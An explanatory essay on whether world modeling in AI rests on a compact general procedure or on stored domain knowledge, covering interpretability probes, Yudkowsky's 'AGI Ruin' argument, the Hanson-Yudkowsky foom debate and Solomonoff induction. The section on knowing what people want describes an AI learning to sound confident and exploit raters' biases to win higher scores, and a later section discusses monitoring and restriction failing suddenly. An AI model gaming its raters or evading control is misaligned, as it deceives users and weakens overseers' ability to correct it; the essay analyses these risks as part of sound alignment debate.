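# World modeling: a general skill or accumulated knowledge of particular domains?

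## Having a world model and being able to build one

World modeling is building an internal representation of an environment and using it to predict what the environment will do. Psychologists study it in people and animals, engineers build it into robots, and it has become a large research subject in artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree about whether skill at world modeling comes from one compact procedure for working out how any environment behaves or from a large store of facts and rules about particular environments already encountered. The answer matters for AI safety because some arguments for catastrophic risk from AI assume that good prediction has a simple core that applies to every subject and that good values have no such core.

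### Two players and an unfamiliar game

Suppose a chess master and a person who picks up games quickly sit down to a board game that neither has seen, and nobody tells them the rules. The game is a variant of Othello that Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) devised for *MetaOthello*, a study of neural networks. Players take turns placing white and black pieces on an eight-by-eight board. A player may place a piece only next to one of the same color, and opposing pieces caught between two of the player's own are removed.

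The master has an excellent model of chess and, when shown a position from a real game, can name the likely replies and follow their consequences for several moves. Almost none of this helps with the new game. The learner has no comparable model of anything, but watches a few turns, guesses a rule, tries a move to test it, and revises the guess if the opponent objects. After a few games, the learner knows the starting position, which moves are legal and what each one does. The master may need longer to learn the same things, despite knowing far more about chess than the learner ever will.

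The learner ends up with a *world model*, an internal representation that a system uses to predict the state of an environment and how it changes. The learner's *modeling procedure*, which is whatever a system does to get from observations to a world model, consisted of watching, guessing and testing. A person can have many world models but a poor procedure for making new ones, or the reverse.

Suppose that in the first ten turns every new piece happened to land next to both a white piece and a black one. These observations fit the true rule. They also fit the rule that a new piece must touch at least one other piece, and the silly rule that it must touch its own color until turn eleven and may go anywhere afterwards. The learner cannot choose among these rules from the observations alone, so it must lean toward one before testing it. This lean is an *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learner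 to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the same data. The master has one too, and it may have come from chess. Chess pieces capture by moving onto the enemy's square, so the master may look for the cause of a capture in the wrong place. An inductive bias can therefore come from earlier learning, which makes the dispute harder to settle.

Neural networks have their own inductive biases, which come from their design and training. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) presents a theory in which learning a world model depends on a bias toward low complexity, combined with the training task and the network's architecture.

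### The parts of a world model

The idea of a model in the head is usually traced to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on the model before acting. On his account, a thinker makes a prediction by translating outside events into symbols, reasoning from those symbols to others, and translating the result back into events. For example, an engineer turns a planned bridge into numbers, calculates whether it will bear a train, and then builds it.

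Craik did not think that this required a mind. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, combined oscillations of various frequencies so that its output followed the height of the tide at a given place. It shared what Craik called a "relation-structure" with the tide, which means that it worked in the same way in the respects that mattered for the prediction, even though it looked nothing like the sea.

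The tide predictor is also a clear example of a world model without a procedure for building one. Kelvin had done the modeling, and the machine could not have learned to model something else, such as bridges. Craik saw that brains differ in this respect, and asked how the nervous system calculates in a way "so much more universal and flexible than any other". He suggested that a nervous system only has to combine patterns of excitation, whereas most physical mechanisms are limited by their materials.

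Modern definitions divide a world model into parts. An environment has a *state*, the facts about it at one moment that suffice to predict what can come next. It has a rule of change, which gives the next state from the present state and any action taken. And it has a link from state to observation, which fixes what an observer sees. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write the two relations, for an environment without chance, as

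s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)) and x(t) = g(s(t)),

where s is the state, a the action and x the observation at time t. A photograph of a chessboard is an observation. It falls short of the state, because it does not show whose turn it is or whether a king has already moved and so lost the right to castle.

The information a state should include depends on what one wants to predict. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a representation used to predict whether a drawer will open can leave out the texture of the wood but must keep track of the latch. A system that renders the drawer from a new angle would need the texture.

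A learned model needs an encoder, which turns observations into an internal code for the state, and a learned rule that moves the code forward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call such a model faithful when it meets two conditions. First, encoding the state that follows an action must give the same code as encoding the current state and then applying the learned rule. If r(s) is the code for state s, f is the world's actual transition rule and f̂ is the learned one, then f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a. Second, different states must have different codes. Without this condition, a useless model that gave every state the same code would count as faithful, because it would always predict its next code correctly.

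### A readable state or a working simulator

In interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, a world model is a representation from which an observer can recover the state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera feeds a network that drives the motors, and the network's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) may encode the robot's position on a floor plan. If a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can compute that position from the activations, the network contains a world model. Researchers call a small classifier trained for this purpose a *probe*. For a world model to count as learned, Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function can compute the position directly from the camera image. Otherwise, the network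 may only be passing that information along. Their criteria do not require the network to represent what would happen if the robot turned left.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act to earn reward, "world model" means a simulator. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the narrow definition common in that field in their survey *World Models*: a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, together with a predictor of reward. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) popularized this sense in an earlier paper, also titled *World Models*. They trained a large network to represent a game environment in compressed form, then trained a small controller to act using it.

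A system can have a world model in one sense but not the other. Li and colleagues note that a network like Ha and Schmidhuber's does not necessarily contain a world model by the interpretability criteria. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found the reverse when they tested three kinds of agent with learned simulators on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Probes recovered positions from the agents' internal codes with little error in most conditions, and velocities less accurately. But when the agents learned from images, their predictions of the pole's motion diverged from its real path within 30 control steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Two of the three kinds of agent could still earn high rewards, so success at a task is weak evidence of an accurate simulator. Three toy tasks cannot show how common the problem is.

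Researchers do not agree on what "world model" means. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) reserves the term for representations that change over time and reflect the consequences of actions, which rules out a static encoding of the present state. The company World Labs, in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), applies it to systems that output images, states or actions. ABC News reported in June 2026 that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, complained that the term was becoming a buzzword. He uses it for something that lets an agent predict the results of its own actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that, as a result of this confusion, a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its pictures look and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves performance, so progress by one standard is little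 evidence of progress by the other. On the broad definition, which includes both the state and its changes, a readable state inside a network is evidence of part of a world model.

### Why predicting the next item might produce one

Much of the evidence comes from *sequence models*, which are trained to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a word or a game move. In training, the model receives the beginning of a sequence, without any explanation of what the items stand for, and assigns a probability to each possible next item. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next item more probable.

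Board games show why learning to predict might produce a world model. Chawla and colleagues define a game by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how a move changes the board. If players choose at random among the legal moves, the best possible prediction gives each of n legal moves a probability of 1/n and every other move zero. Earlier moves affect which moves are legal only through the board they have produced. With eight choices a turn, there are about a billion possible sequences of ten moves, far too many to store an answer for each. Many of these sequences lead to the same board, so a model can predict well with less memory by keeping track of the board.

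A system can also predict accurately without a world model. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and they see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. A patchwork of *heuristics*, local rules that are usually right in the cases they cover, falls between the table and the true rules. Because low error alone doesn't show which method a network uses, researchers looked inside Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves.

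The same reasoning extends to language, though with less certainty. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that text is full of events, actions and their consequences. Predicting the end of a sentence about a dropped glass is, in effect, predicting what happens to dropped glasses. *From Tokens to States* (2026) goes further, classing language models as a special case of world models, whereas LeCun contrasts "word models" with "world models".

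### Three meanings of "compact"

People who claim that world modeling rests on a compact procedure may mean that the procedure is short to write down, that it isn't made of many narrow parts, or that it learns a new domain quickly. Shortness has a formal measure called description length, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces something. People often switch between these meanings, but a system can have one of these properties and lack the others.

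The tic-tac-toe table, for example, needs roughly half a million entries, one for each sequence of moves that can occur. A short program that plays through every possible game can print the whole table, so the table is compact in description length. It is not compact in any other sense, because each entry covers a single case and the table doesn't help in learning any other game.

Some learning algorithms are short and unified but can need a great deal of experience to learn a domain. Zidan and colleagues cite the Dreamer agents, which use one algorithmic framework for tasks from simple control to much more varied domains. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents train for millions or billions of steps on established benchmarks such as Atari and Go, while people adapt to a new game from limited experience.

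A learner can also be fast because of a large and miscellaneous memory. Suppose the quick learner at the table has played four hundred board games and remembers how each one worked. Several of them had flanking and adjacency rules, so the learner recognizes the new game's parts within minutes. An onlooker could not tell this learner from one with a superb general method unless the next game had rules unlike any of the four hundred. Ying and colleagues propose a similar test for AI systems, which would measure how efficiently a system works out the rules of games when those rules are new and hidden.

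### The two views and what they predict

On the *general-procedure view*, skill at world modeling is mostly one compact procedure that works across domains. On the *stored-knowledge view*, it is mostly a large stock of *domain knowledge*, meaning facts and rules that each help prediction in one domain and little elsewhere.

Both views allow for stored knowledge and a procedure for acquiring it, since a chess master relies on stored knowledge and some procedure produced it. Ying and colleagues include both by placing a person's model of one particular environment, such as a mental map of New York City, beneath more abstract models, such as an understanding of physics, that still apply in another city. The abstract models serve as an inductive bias, because they make some specific models more probable than others before any observation arrives. But an understanding of physics is also knowledge,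 and the dispute is partly about whether to count it as part of a general procedure or as very widely useful content.

The two views lead to different expectations about *transfer*, the gain in one task that comes from having learned another. If the general-procedure view is right, systems that learn one domain well should tend to learn unrelated ones well, and improving the procedure should help in every domain. If the stored-knowledge view is right, gains should shrink as the new task grows less like the old one, and experts working outside their subject should do little better than novices. The finding that expertise often fails to transfer fits the stored-knowledge view, but it does not refute the general-procedure view, because expertise may consist of finished world models while the procedure that built them remains general. A better test compares how fast people or systems learn something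 unfamiliar to all of them.

The general-procedure view suggests that a network has a common way of representing and updating states, which it reuses from one environment to the next. The stored-knowledge view suggests that it has many separate mechanisms, each active in its own cases and some inconsistent with others. According to Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (September 2025), the generative AI of the time appeared to learn such "bags of heuristics". Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defends a milder position, the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which holds that networks often capture real regularities, but in locally reliable fragments that they seldom unify into a few reusable principles. Freeborn treats the contrast as one of degree, with pure memorization at one end and a compact model that holds across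 many conditions at the other.

Evidence of this kind bears most directly on the finished world model. A general procedure can produce a patchwork, and the usual method of training networks may be an example, since it is short and the same for every domain, whatever ends up in the weights. But a trained network can also learn a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. The network then has a modeling procedure of its own, and the two views disagree about whether that procedure is general or depends on how closely the new task resembles the training data.

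Finally, the two sides disagree about how much a good predictor must store. If prediction relies on a general procedure, a small system could predict well in a new domain after a modest number of observations, and most of what a large system stores would be reference material it could look up instead. If prediction relies on stored knowledge, the storage needed grows with the number of domains, and removing the knowledge would remove most of the skill. Both sides expect any system that answers questions about history to store a lot, because no procedure can work out the date of a treaty. To distinguish the two views, we need cases where the system is given every fact it needs and still has to work out what will happen next.

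## The argument that prediction has a simple core, and the reply that it is mostly content

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies on the general-procedure view in one of the best-known arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's, to kill everyone. In points 21 and 22, which concern world modeling, he argues that an AI's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will. *Alignment* usually means that an AI pursues the goals its developers intended. Yudkowsky would accept much less than that, namely a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing a billion people.

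### Yudkowsky's five premises

The two points contain five premises:

1. There is roughly one right answer to the question of what an environment is like, and roughly one to the question of how to find out.
2. Training penalizes wrong predictions. It also penalizes faulty ways of revising beliefs, because these produce more wrong predictions.
3. Structured environments have enough in common for one simple core of reasoning to work in all of them.
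4. A simple process of repeated correction finds this core. Natural selection is one such process, and gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, is another.
5. Nothing corrects a wrong goal in the same way, and good goals have no simple core.

Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities will generalize further than alignment once they start to generalize far.

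His example is human evolution. For as long as our ancestors existed, natural selection strictly favored one outcome, the spread of an individual's genes. It produced minds that could reason well enough to reach the Moon, which none of those ancestors had practiced. But most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible, and they used contraception once it became available. The ability to reason carried over to the modern world without the original aim. Yudkowsky calls this the only known case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence. He expects critics to reply that gradient descent differs from natural selection, for instance in how much information each correction carries, and he answers that they have no second case to cite. That is true, but a single case is weak evidence about a different process.

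### One truth and several ways to reach it

The next high tide at a port has one true height. A physicist can calculate it from the pull of the Moon and the Sun, while Kelvin's tide predictor added up oscillations fitted to past records. The two methods agree but have little in common, so a single true answer does not imply a single way to reach it. Yudkowsky allows for some variety, since he writes of "a single bucket of answers". But for prediction to have a simple core, the methods that reach those answers would have to share something that also helps to predict, say, an election.

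Probability theory is the best candidate. Thane Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a few simple requirements on consistent reasoning are enough to fix the axioms of probability. Anything that reasons correctly would then have to follow them. For two hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence e, the rule for revising beliefs is

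P(A|e) / P(B|e) = [P(e|A) / P(e|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Suppose an unfamiliar board game follows either rule A, which allows a choice of four squares on each turn, or rule B, which allows eight. Players choose at random among the allowed squares. A move that both rules permit is then twice as probable under A. Ten such moves multiply the odds in favor of A by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

A chemist and a detective could both use Bayes' rule, so part of good prediction is compact and universal. But the rule does not supply the hypotheses or their starting probabilities. Those depend on the learner's inductive bias, which may itself come from a great deal of earlier experience.

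### What a failed prediction corrects

A chemist expects two liquids to mix, and they separate. The chemist might correct a belief about these two liquids, a general rule about which liquids mix, or the habit of trusting a rule after two trials. Only the habit is part of a modeling procedure that would help outside chemistry, and the chemist can fix the prediction without changing the habit.

Gradient descent has no separate step for repairing the procedure. It changes each weight w by −η ∂L/∂w, where L measures the error and η is a small number that sets the step size. Every weight that affected the error changes, whether it stores a fact about liquids or does part of a general method. A general method has an advantage because mistakes about chemistry, chess and grammar can all push it in the same direction, while only mistakes about chemistry push on a fact about liquids. This advantage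 should be largest when the data are varied and the network has little room to memorize them, because a network with plenty of room can remove its errors by storing corrections. The degree to which the second premise is true therefore depends on the data and the network, and Yudkowsky does not estimate it.

Training also penalizes only the errors that occur in training. Yudkowsky uses this point to argue that a system can behave well on every test case and still have a goal that leads to disaster elsewhere. Similarly, a network can predict accurately without having learned the underlying law. But a system that keeps learning after training will encounter observations that contradict its false beliefs, and can correct them, whereas no observation will contradict a wrong goal. This difference between beliefs and goals is the strongest part of the argument, and it doesn't require world modeling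 to be simple.

### Whether a simple core exists, and whether training finds it

Ruthenis gives a reason to expect a common core. Any agent is part of a world too large to fit inside its mind, so it has to summarize. The world allows this. A person can predict a thrown ball, for example, without tracking its particles. But each level of summary has its own rules, and a market does not behave like a trader. An agent that can't know in advance what the next level will be like needs the ability to model anything. This argument shows that a fully general modeler would be useful, but not that one exists or that it would be simple.

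*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, another LessWrong essay, cites evidence from the human brain against a general procedure for perception. People with prosopagnosia cannot tell faces apart but can still tell objects apart, while people with a much rarer condition can tell faces apart but not objects. The skill with faces also becomes narrower with experience. At six months, babies are about as good at distinguishing monkey faces as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. This is weaker evidence about reasoning, which evolved far more recently and has had less time to specialize. It also concerns the finished skill, and a general learning procedure that saw mostly human faces might narrow in the same way.

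Yudkowsky's main evidence that training can find powerful methods is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without using any human games. This is a good counterexample to the idea that a machine must get its knowledge from humans. But most subjects, unlike Go, have no exact rules and don't allow unlimited practice.

Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* suggests that a sufficiently powerful system that learned to recognize handwriting from enough handwritten treatises could end up able to discuss philosophy, because guessing an illegible word often requires following the argument around it. But the treatises supply the philosophy, so a large store of content would explain the result as well as a simple core would. Ruthenis quotes a further caution: a model with low enough error might have to be intelligent, but this doesn't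 prove that training will reach such low error in practice, and some methods that are universal in theory would need computers bigger than the universe.

### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

One objection to the last premise is that people are part of the environment, so an accurate world model would include what they value. If training corrects mistakes about chemistry, it should also correct mistakes about what people value.

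The standard answer is that knowing what people want differs from wanting it. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do. *AGI Ruin* adds that an accurate model of people can make things worse. Suppose human raters score an AI's answers and tend to give confident ones higher marks. The best prediction of their scores includes this bias, so a system that aims for high scores will learn to sound confident even when it is wrong. A more accurate model of the raters would let it exploit them better.

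Description length can express a stronger version of the objection. Let K(V) be the length of the shortest program that specifies human values, and K(V|M) the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also consult a world model M. Even if K(V) is enormous, K(V|M) may be short, because the program only has to pick out the part of M that already describes what people want. If so, good values would add little to the description length of a good world model.

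Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows how to make the addition. Training can reward a system for what its sensors register or for the score it receives, but he thinks no known method makes it care about a particular thing in the world behind those signals. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can learn to use the knowledge a model already has. One reader of Ruthenis's essay framed it as whether rough alignment gets easier as models understand us better, or harder as they come to understand their own situation, and expected it to get harder.

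### Hanson's case for content

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has opposed Yudkowsky's picture since late 2008. In a long series of blog posts, the two men debated whether an AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. They disagreed about foom largely because they disagreed about what makes a mind good at anything.

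Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding within a few years and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson wrote that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as key ideas, and that these insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed a few key ideas. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had taken over the world where Engelbart had failed to, and credited this to advantages that accumulate and feed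 back into the system that produced them.

In *I Heart CYC* (December 2008) Hanson applied the same idea to minds. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could modify its own rules. Lenat concluded from it that AI researchers overrated architecture (the general design of a system) and that their programs learned slowly because they knew so little. He then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a database by hand until the program knew enough to learn by reading. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible.

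*The Betterness Explosion* (2011) is a parody of the opposing view. Hanson imagines someone who discovers a grand theory of betterness, uses it to become healthier, richer and better organized, and then uses these gains to improve the theory. Soon this person is making better jokes and starting better businesses. The story is absurd because nothing that improves a joke also improves a business. Hanson thinks "general intelligence" may similarly be a label for many separate skills that happen to be useful. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he said the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. In the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), he told the writer Richard Hanania that business firms are superintelligences that already exist and improve only slowly.

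### Replies to Hanson

Several readers of the parody objected that "betterness" has no common mechanism because it is just a word for whatever people like. Intelligence might have one. A forecaster can at least score predictions of rainfall and of chess moves the same way, by the probability each gave to what happened. Making either kind of prediction also involves using evidence to choose among hypotheses. Hanson replied that there could be theories of betterness too, and that he only doubted they would add much power. The parody can't show how much prediction in one subject has in common with prediction in another, which is an empirical question.

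In his other reply, Yudkowsky compared species. Humans outcompete animals that have had millions of years longer to adapt, and he attributed this to a better architecture. Hanson answered in the 2011 debate that if some humans were given better brain architecture but left in a forest with none of our culture, the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have accumulated so much. Each had picked a comparison that favored his side. Architecture and accumulated knowledge both matter, since neither a chimpanzee raised in a library nor an unusually gifted person without one becomes a physicist.

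### The debate after large language models

Large language models provide some evidence for each man's view. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. He had proposed testing such systems by replacing every English name in the database with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. A chess computer would play as well as before, while Cyc would be able to do little beyond some counting and logic. Modern systems do not use Cyc's facts, and they can pass a small version of the test. Ruthenis gives the example of telling a language model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asking for 3 plus vulpnftj. The model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that name before.

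Hanson was right that content would matter. Developers train language models on a large fraction of everything people have written, and they put great effort into choosing the mixture. Hanson also came closer than Yudkowsky on computing power. Yudkowsky estimated in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's, but progress since then has depended on enormous increases in hardware. Hanson also expected AI designs to converge, so that one group's improvements would help others, while Yudkowsky expected them to remain too different for that. Most leading systems now use variants of one design, the transformer.

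But that convergence also supports Yudkowsky's view, because a single, fairly simple design learns law, chemistry and programming without engineers building a separate module for each. Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a simpler architecture and generalized more widely than even he had argued. He did not clearly predict this during the debate, so it supports his general view more than his record as a forecaster.

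In *AI Architecture*, Hanson judged language models about as impressive for their time as the best systems of earlier decades were for theirs. He doubted that more hardware and data alone would turn them into AGI. Models have improved greatly since then, but developers have also changed how they train them, so the improvement is not a clean test of his claim.

The evidence suggests that good prediction requires both a simple core and a lot of content. The learning method is short and general, as Yudkowsky expected, but it works well only with a vast amount of content, as Hanson expected. The evidence does not show whether the trained network handles a new subject by a general procedure or by recombining what it has stored.

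### Compact or ensemble

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* distinguishes two hypotheses, using "compact" to mean not composed of many narrow parts. On the compact hypothesis, a single kind of algorithm predicts well across real-world domains. On the ensemble hypothesis, efficient prediction comes from combining many narrow predictors, and an AI usually has to learn a new domain to predict well in it.

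The author concludes that an ensemble would progress slowly. In some uses of prediction, such as selling insurance at odds that match one's beliefs, each gain in accuracy is worth less than the one before. If the first gain is worth a and each later gain is worth r times the previous one, with r below 1, the total can never exceed a + ar + ar² + … = a/(1 − r). When r is one half, all future study of the subject is worth at most twice the first gain. An ensemble would face this limit separately in every domain, so its progress would perhaps not be worth the effort, whereas a compact predictor could carry its gains into domains it had never studied. The author warns that the calculation fails in some settings, including contests where a slightly better forecast wins everything.

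The two views partly overlap, because the author allows an ensemble to generate new narrow predictors for new problems, and whatever generates them is a general procedure. Ruthenis, who defends the opposite view, offers "heuristics generator" as one description of general intelligence. The two sides would then disagree only about how much prediction depends on the generator and how much prior knowledge the generator needs.

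### A sharp threshold of generality

Ruthenis holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. Ruthenis compares it mainly to Turing completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program given enough time and memory. A machine that falls just short of Turing completeness cannot run every program, however large the machine is. Ruthenis thinks human thought is similarly universal, limited only by memory and speed.

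An example in the essay's discussion illustrates the supposed ability. If you lost all memory of tic-tac-toe, were told the rules, and had an hour before playing a machine that moves at random, you would probably win easily without hundreds of practice games. You would notice from the rules that the center square is valuable. According to Ruthenis, general intelligence is whatever lets a person go from a description of an environment to a good strategy without experience of that environment.

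On this account, language models only appear to do the same. Ruthenis describes them as a tree of stored modules with blanks to fill in. A module low in the tree has a blank for a variable's name, which explains the vulpnftj example, and a higher one has blanks for a whole kind of mathematical problem. With enough modules, the system could play a new board game by blending the strategies for two old ones. Ruthenis admits that this makes the theory hard to test.

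A commenter, cfoster0, raised the most serious objections. Turing completeness is such a low threshold that extremely simple machines pass it, and passing it did not make them clever. If intelligence has a threshold like this, we may have crossed it decades ago, and all the progress since then may have come from better content. Chess, language and art all turned out to be possible without the core of generality they once seemed to need. cfoster0 also attributed the gap between humans and other animals to language and culture, which let people accumulate what they learn. Ruthenis replied that animals have no culture like ours because they lack the general algorithm that would make it useful. Another reader suggested that human hands might explain the difference instead, since intelligence is more useful to an animal that can use tools.

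In one answer, Ruthenis concedes a good deal to Hanson. Ruthenis says that if a simple general algorithm worked without a large store of knowledge, researchers would have found it in the last century. So even on this strongly general view, a system needs a great deal of content, in the form of a complicated world model and many heuristics, before its core algorithm is useful.

Other readers doubted that the threshold is sharp. One noted that the sum a/(1 − r) is 2a when r is 0.5 and 10a when r is 0.9, and grows without limit as r approaches 1. A steady rise in some underlying ability could therefore produce large gains well before the threshold. In 2023, Ruthenis could also cite the absence of scientific breakthroughs by language models, but AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Ruthenis could answer that these proofs recombined known ideas,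 but that would mean a system can do important original work without the core. If Ruthenis instead answered that the threshold has now been passed, that would mean passing it was less abrupt than the essay predicted.

### How much of the risk argument depends on compactness

Yudkowsky's argument depends on an AI becoming capable in areas where nobody has checked its goals. This could happen through a simple core or through a very large store of knowledge, since a system that has learned from most of what people have written already knows a lot about persuasion, computer security and chemistry. If such a system had a harmful goal, the danger would not depend on how it acquired its abilities. Raters' mistakes and the difficulty of aiming training at the right thing would also remain problems.

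Whether there is a simple core matters more to the claim that capabilities will generalize *further* than alignment. If only capabilities have one, they should spread to new domains while good behavior does not. If both consist mostly of content, each may extend about as far as the data behind it, and a system could absorb human values from the same books from which it learned chemistry. Hanson has described our cultural inheritance as content that carries both beliefs and values. Yudkowsky could still point out that experience exposes false beliefs, and so helps correct them, but does not expose bad goals. That is enough to support a worry about alignment, but not his confident general rule that capabilities generalize further.

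The two views also differ on how much warning developers would get and how well they could control an AI. Ruthenis expects methods for monitoring or restricting an AI to fail suddenly once it can invent new ways of thinking. *AGI Ruin* similarly claims that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. On the stored-knowledge view, abilities should arrive one domain at a time, which gives developers more opportunity to test each one. Leaving virology out of the training data would then make a system considerably safer, but it would help much less if the system could work out virology from general biology and chemistry.

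## How short a general predictor can be

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how much a good predictor has to contain. Mathematicians have studied an idealized version of this question, in which a predictor is a computer program and its size is its length in bits. Their theory includes a completely general predictor that can be defined in one line, but no computer can run it.

### Description length

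Take two numbers with a thousand digits each. One is a thousand 9s in a row, and the other comes from rolling a ten-sided die. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use a similar pair to explain description length. A short loop can print the 9s. A program that prints the random number almost certainly has to contain the number itself, which takes about 3,320 bits. In symbols, the description length of x is

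K(x) = min{length(p) : U(p) = x},

where U is the computer that runs the program p.

The result depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in one language will run in another if you add an interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on x. The constant can still be large. Someone could design a language in which a single bit prints the random number, so Rathmanner and Hutter assume a "natural" language, though they admit that nobody has rigorously defined the term. A predictor could likewise seem short only because its language contains a great deal of domain knowledge.

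Very few strings have short descriptions. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are at least 11 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by 11 bits or more.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff published the ideal general predictor in 1964. It considers every possible program, discards those whose output doesn't match the observations, and gives each remaining program p a weight of 2^(−length(p)). It then predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. Suppose the observations are 01010101 and only two programs fit them: a 20-bit program that repeats 01 forever, and a 30-bit program that switches to printing only 1s after the eighth symbol. The shorter program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight, so the predictor gives a probability of 1,024/1,025 that the next symbol is 0.

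This method learns quickly. At each step, the probability it gives the correct symbol falls short of 1 by some amount. If the shortest program for the sequence has K bits, these shortfalls add up to at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K, however long the sequence continues. For an environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits, the predictor can give the correct symbol a probability below one half at most about 1,386 times. The limit rises with the complexity of the environment because even an ideal general procedure needs information about its environment, which it gets from observations instead of storage.

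No computer can carry out the vote. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general method identifies all of them, so a computer could never know that it had counted every vote. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any useful method of prediction approximates Solomonoff's in some way, and researchers have trained neural networks to imitate it. Solomonoff's definition shows that general prediction is a coherent idea with a short description, but not that a short program can do it.

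### No free lunch

Solomonoff's predictor has a strong inductive bias toward short programs. A result called the no-free-lunch theorem explains why every learner needs some bias.

If a lamp was lit on each of the last ten mornings, there are two possible records of eleven mornings that begin this way, one with the lamp lit on the eleventh and one with it dark. If every record is equally likely, no method can use the first ten mornings to predict the eleventh better than a coin toss. David Wolpert proved a version of this result in 1996, in which every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases across all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

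The theorem rules out a learner with no inductive bias, because a learner that treats all continuations as equally likely can't learn anything from the past. It also means any guarantee of success depends on an assumption. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that a learning method can be justified relative to the assumptions built into it, but not absolutely.

The theorem averages over all possible records, nearly all of which have no short description, so it does not rule out a single learner that suits a structured world. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are much more compressible. They took tables of data on unrelated subjects, including airline delays, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. They trained convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs,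 to classify these images. The networks performed well even though neighboring pixels were unrelated. A bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained language models with random weights favored simple sequences. A bias toward simplicity can therefore be useful in many domains, and it need not take much space. The researchers mention a nearly state-of-the-art vision model whose code fits in 280 characters.

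This is good evidence that a learner can be short and general, but weaker evidence about what it has to store once it has learned. Airline delays and photographs are both compressible, but because of different regularities, and the researchers still had to train a network on each table.

### Legg's theorems

A program that computers can run might be almost as general as Solomonoff's predictor and just as short. Shane Legg examined this possibility for endless sequences of 0s and 1s in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). A sequence is *computable* if some program prints it. A *predictor* is a program that takes any finite opening of a sequence and always returns a guess about the next symbol. It *learns* a sequence if all its guesses are correct after some point. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

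Even so, no predictor learns every computable sequence. For any predictor p, a programmer can write a program that runs p on the symbols so far and prints the opposite of its guess. Suppose p starts by guessing 0 and afterwards guesses that each symbol will be the same as the last. The program prints 1, so p guesses 1, so the program prints 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is 101010…, and p gets every symbol wrong. The program needs only p and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence ω that it prints is at most slightly more complex than p:

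K(ω) < K(p) + c,

where c is a constant.

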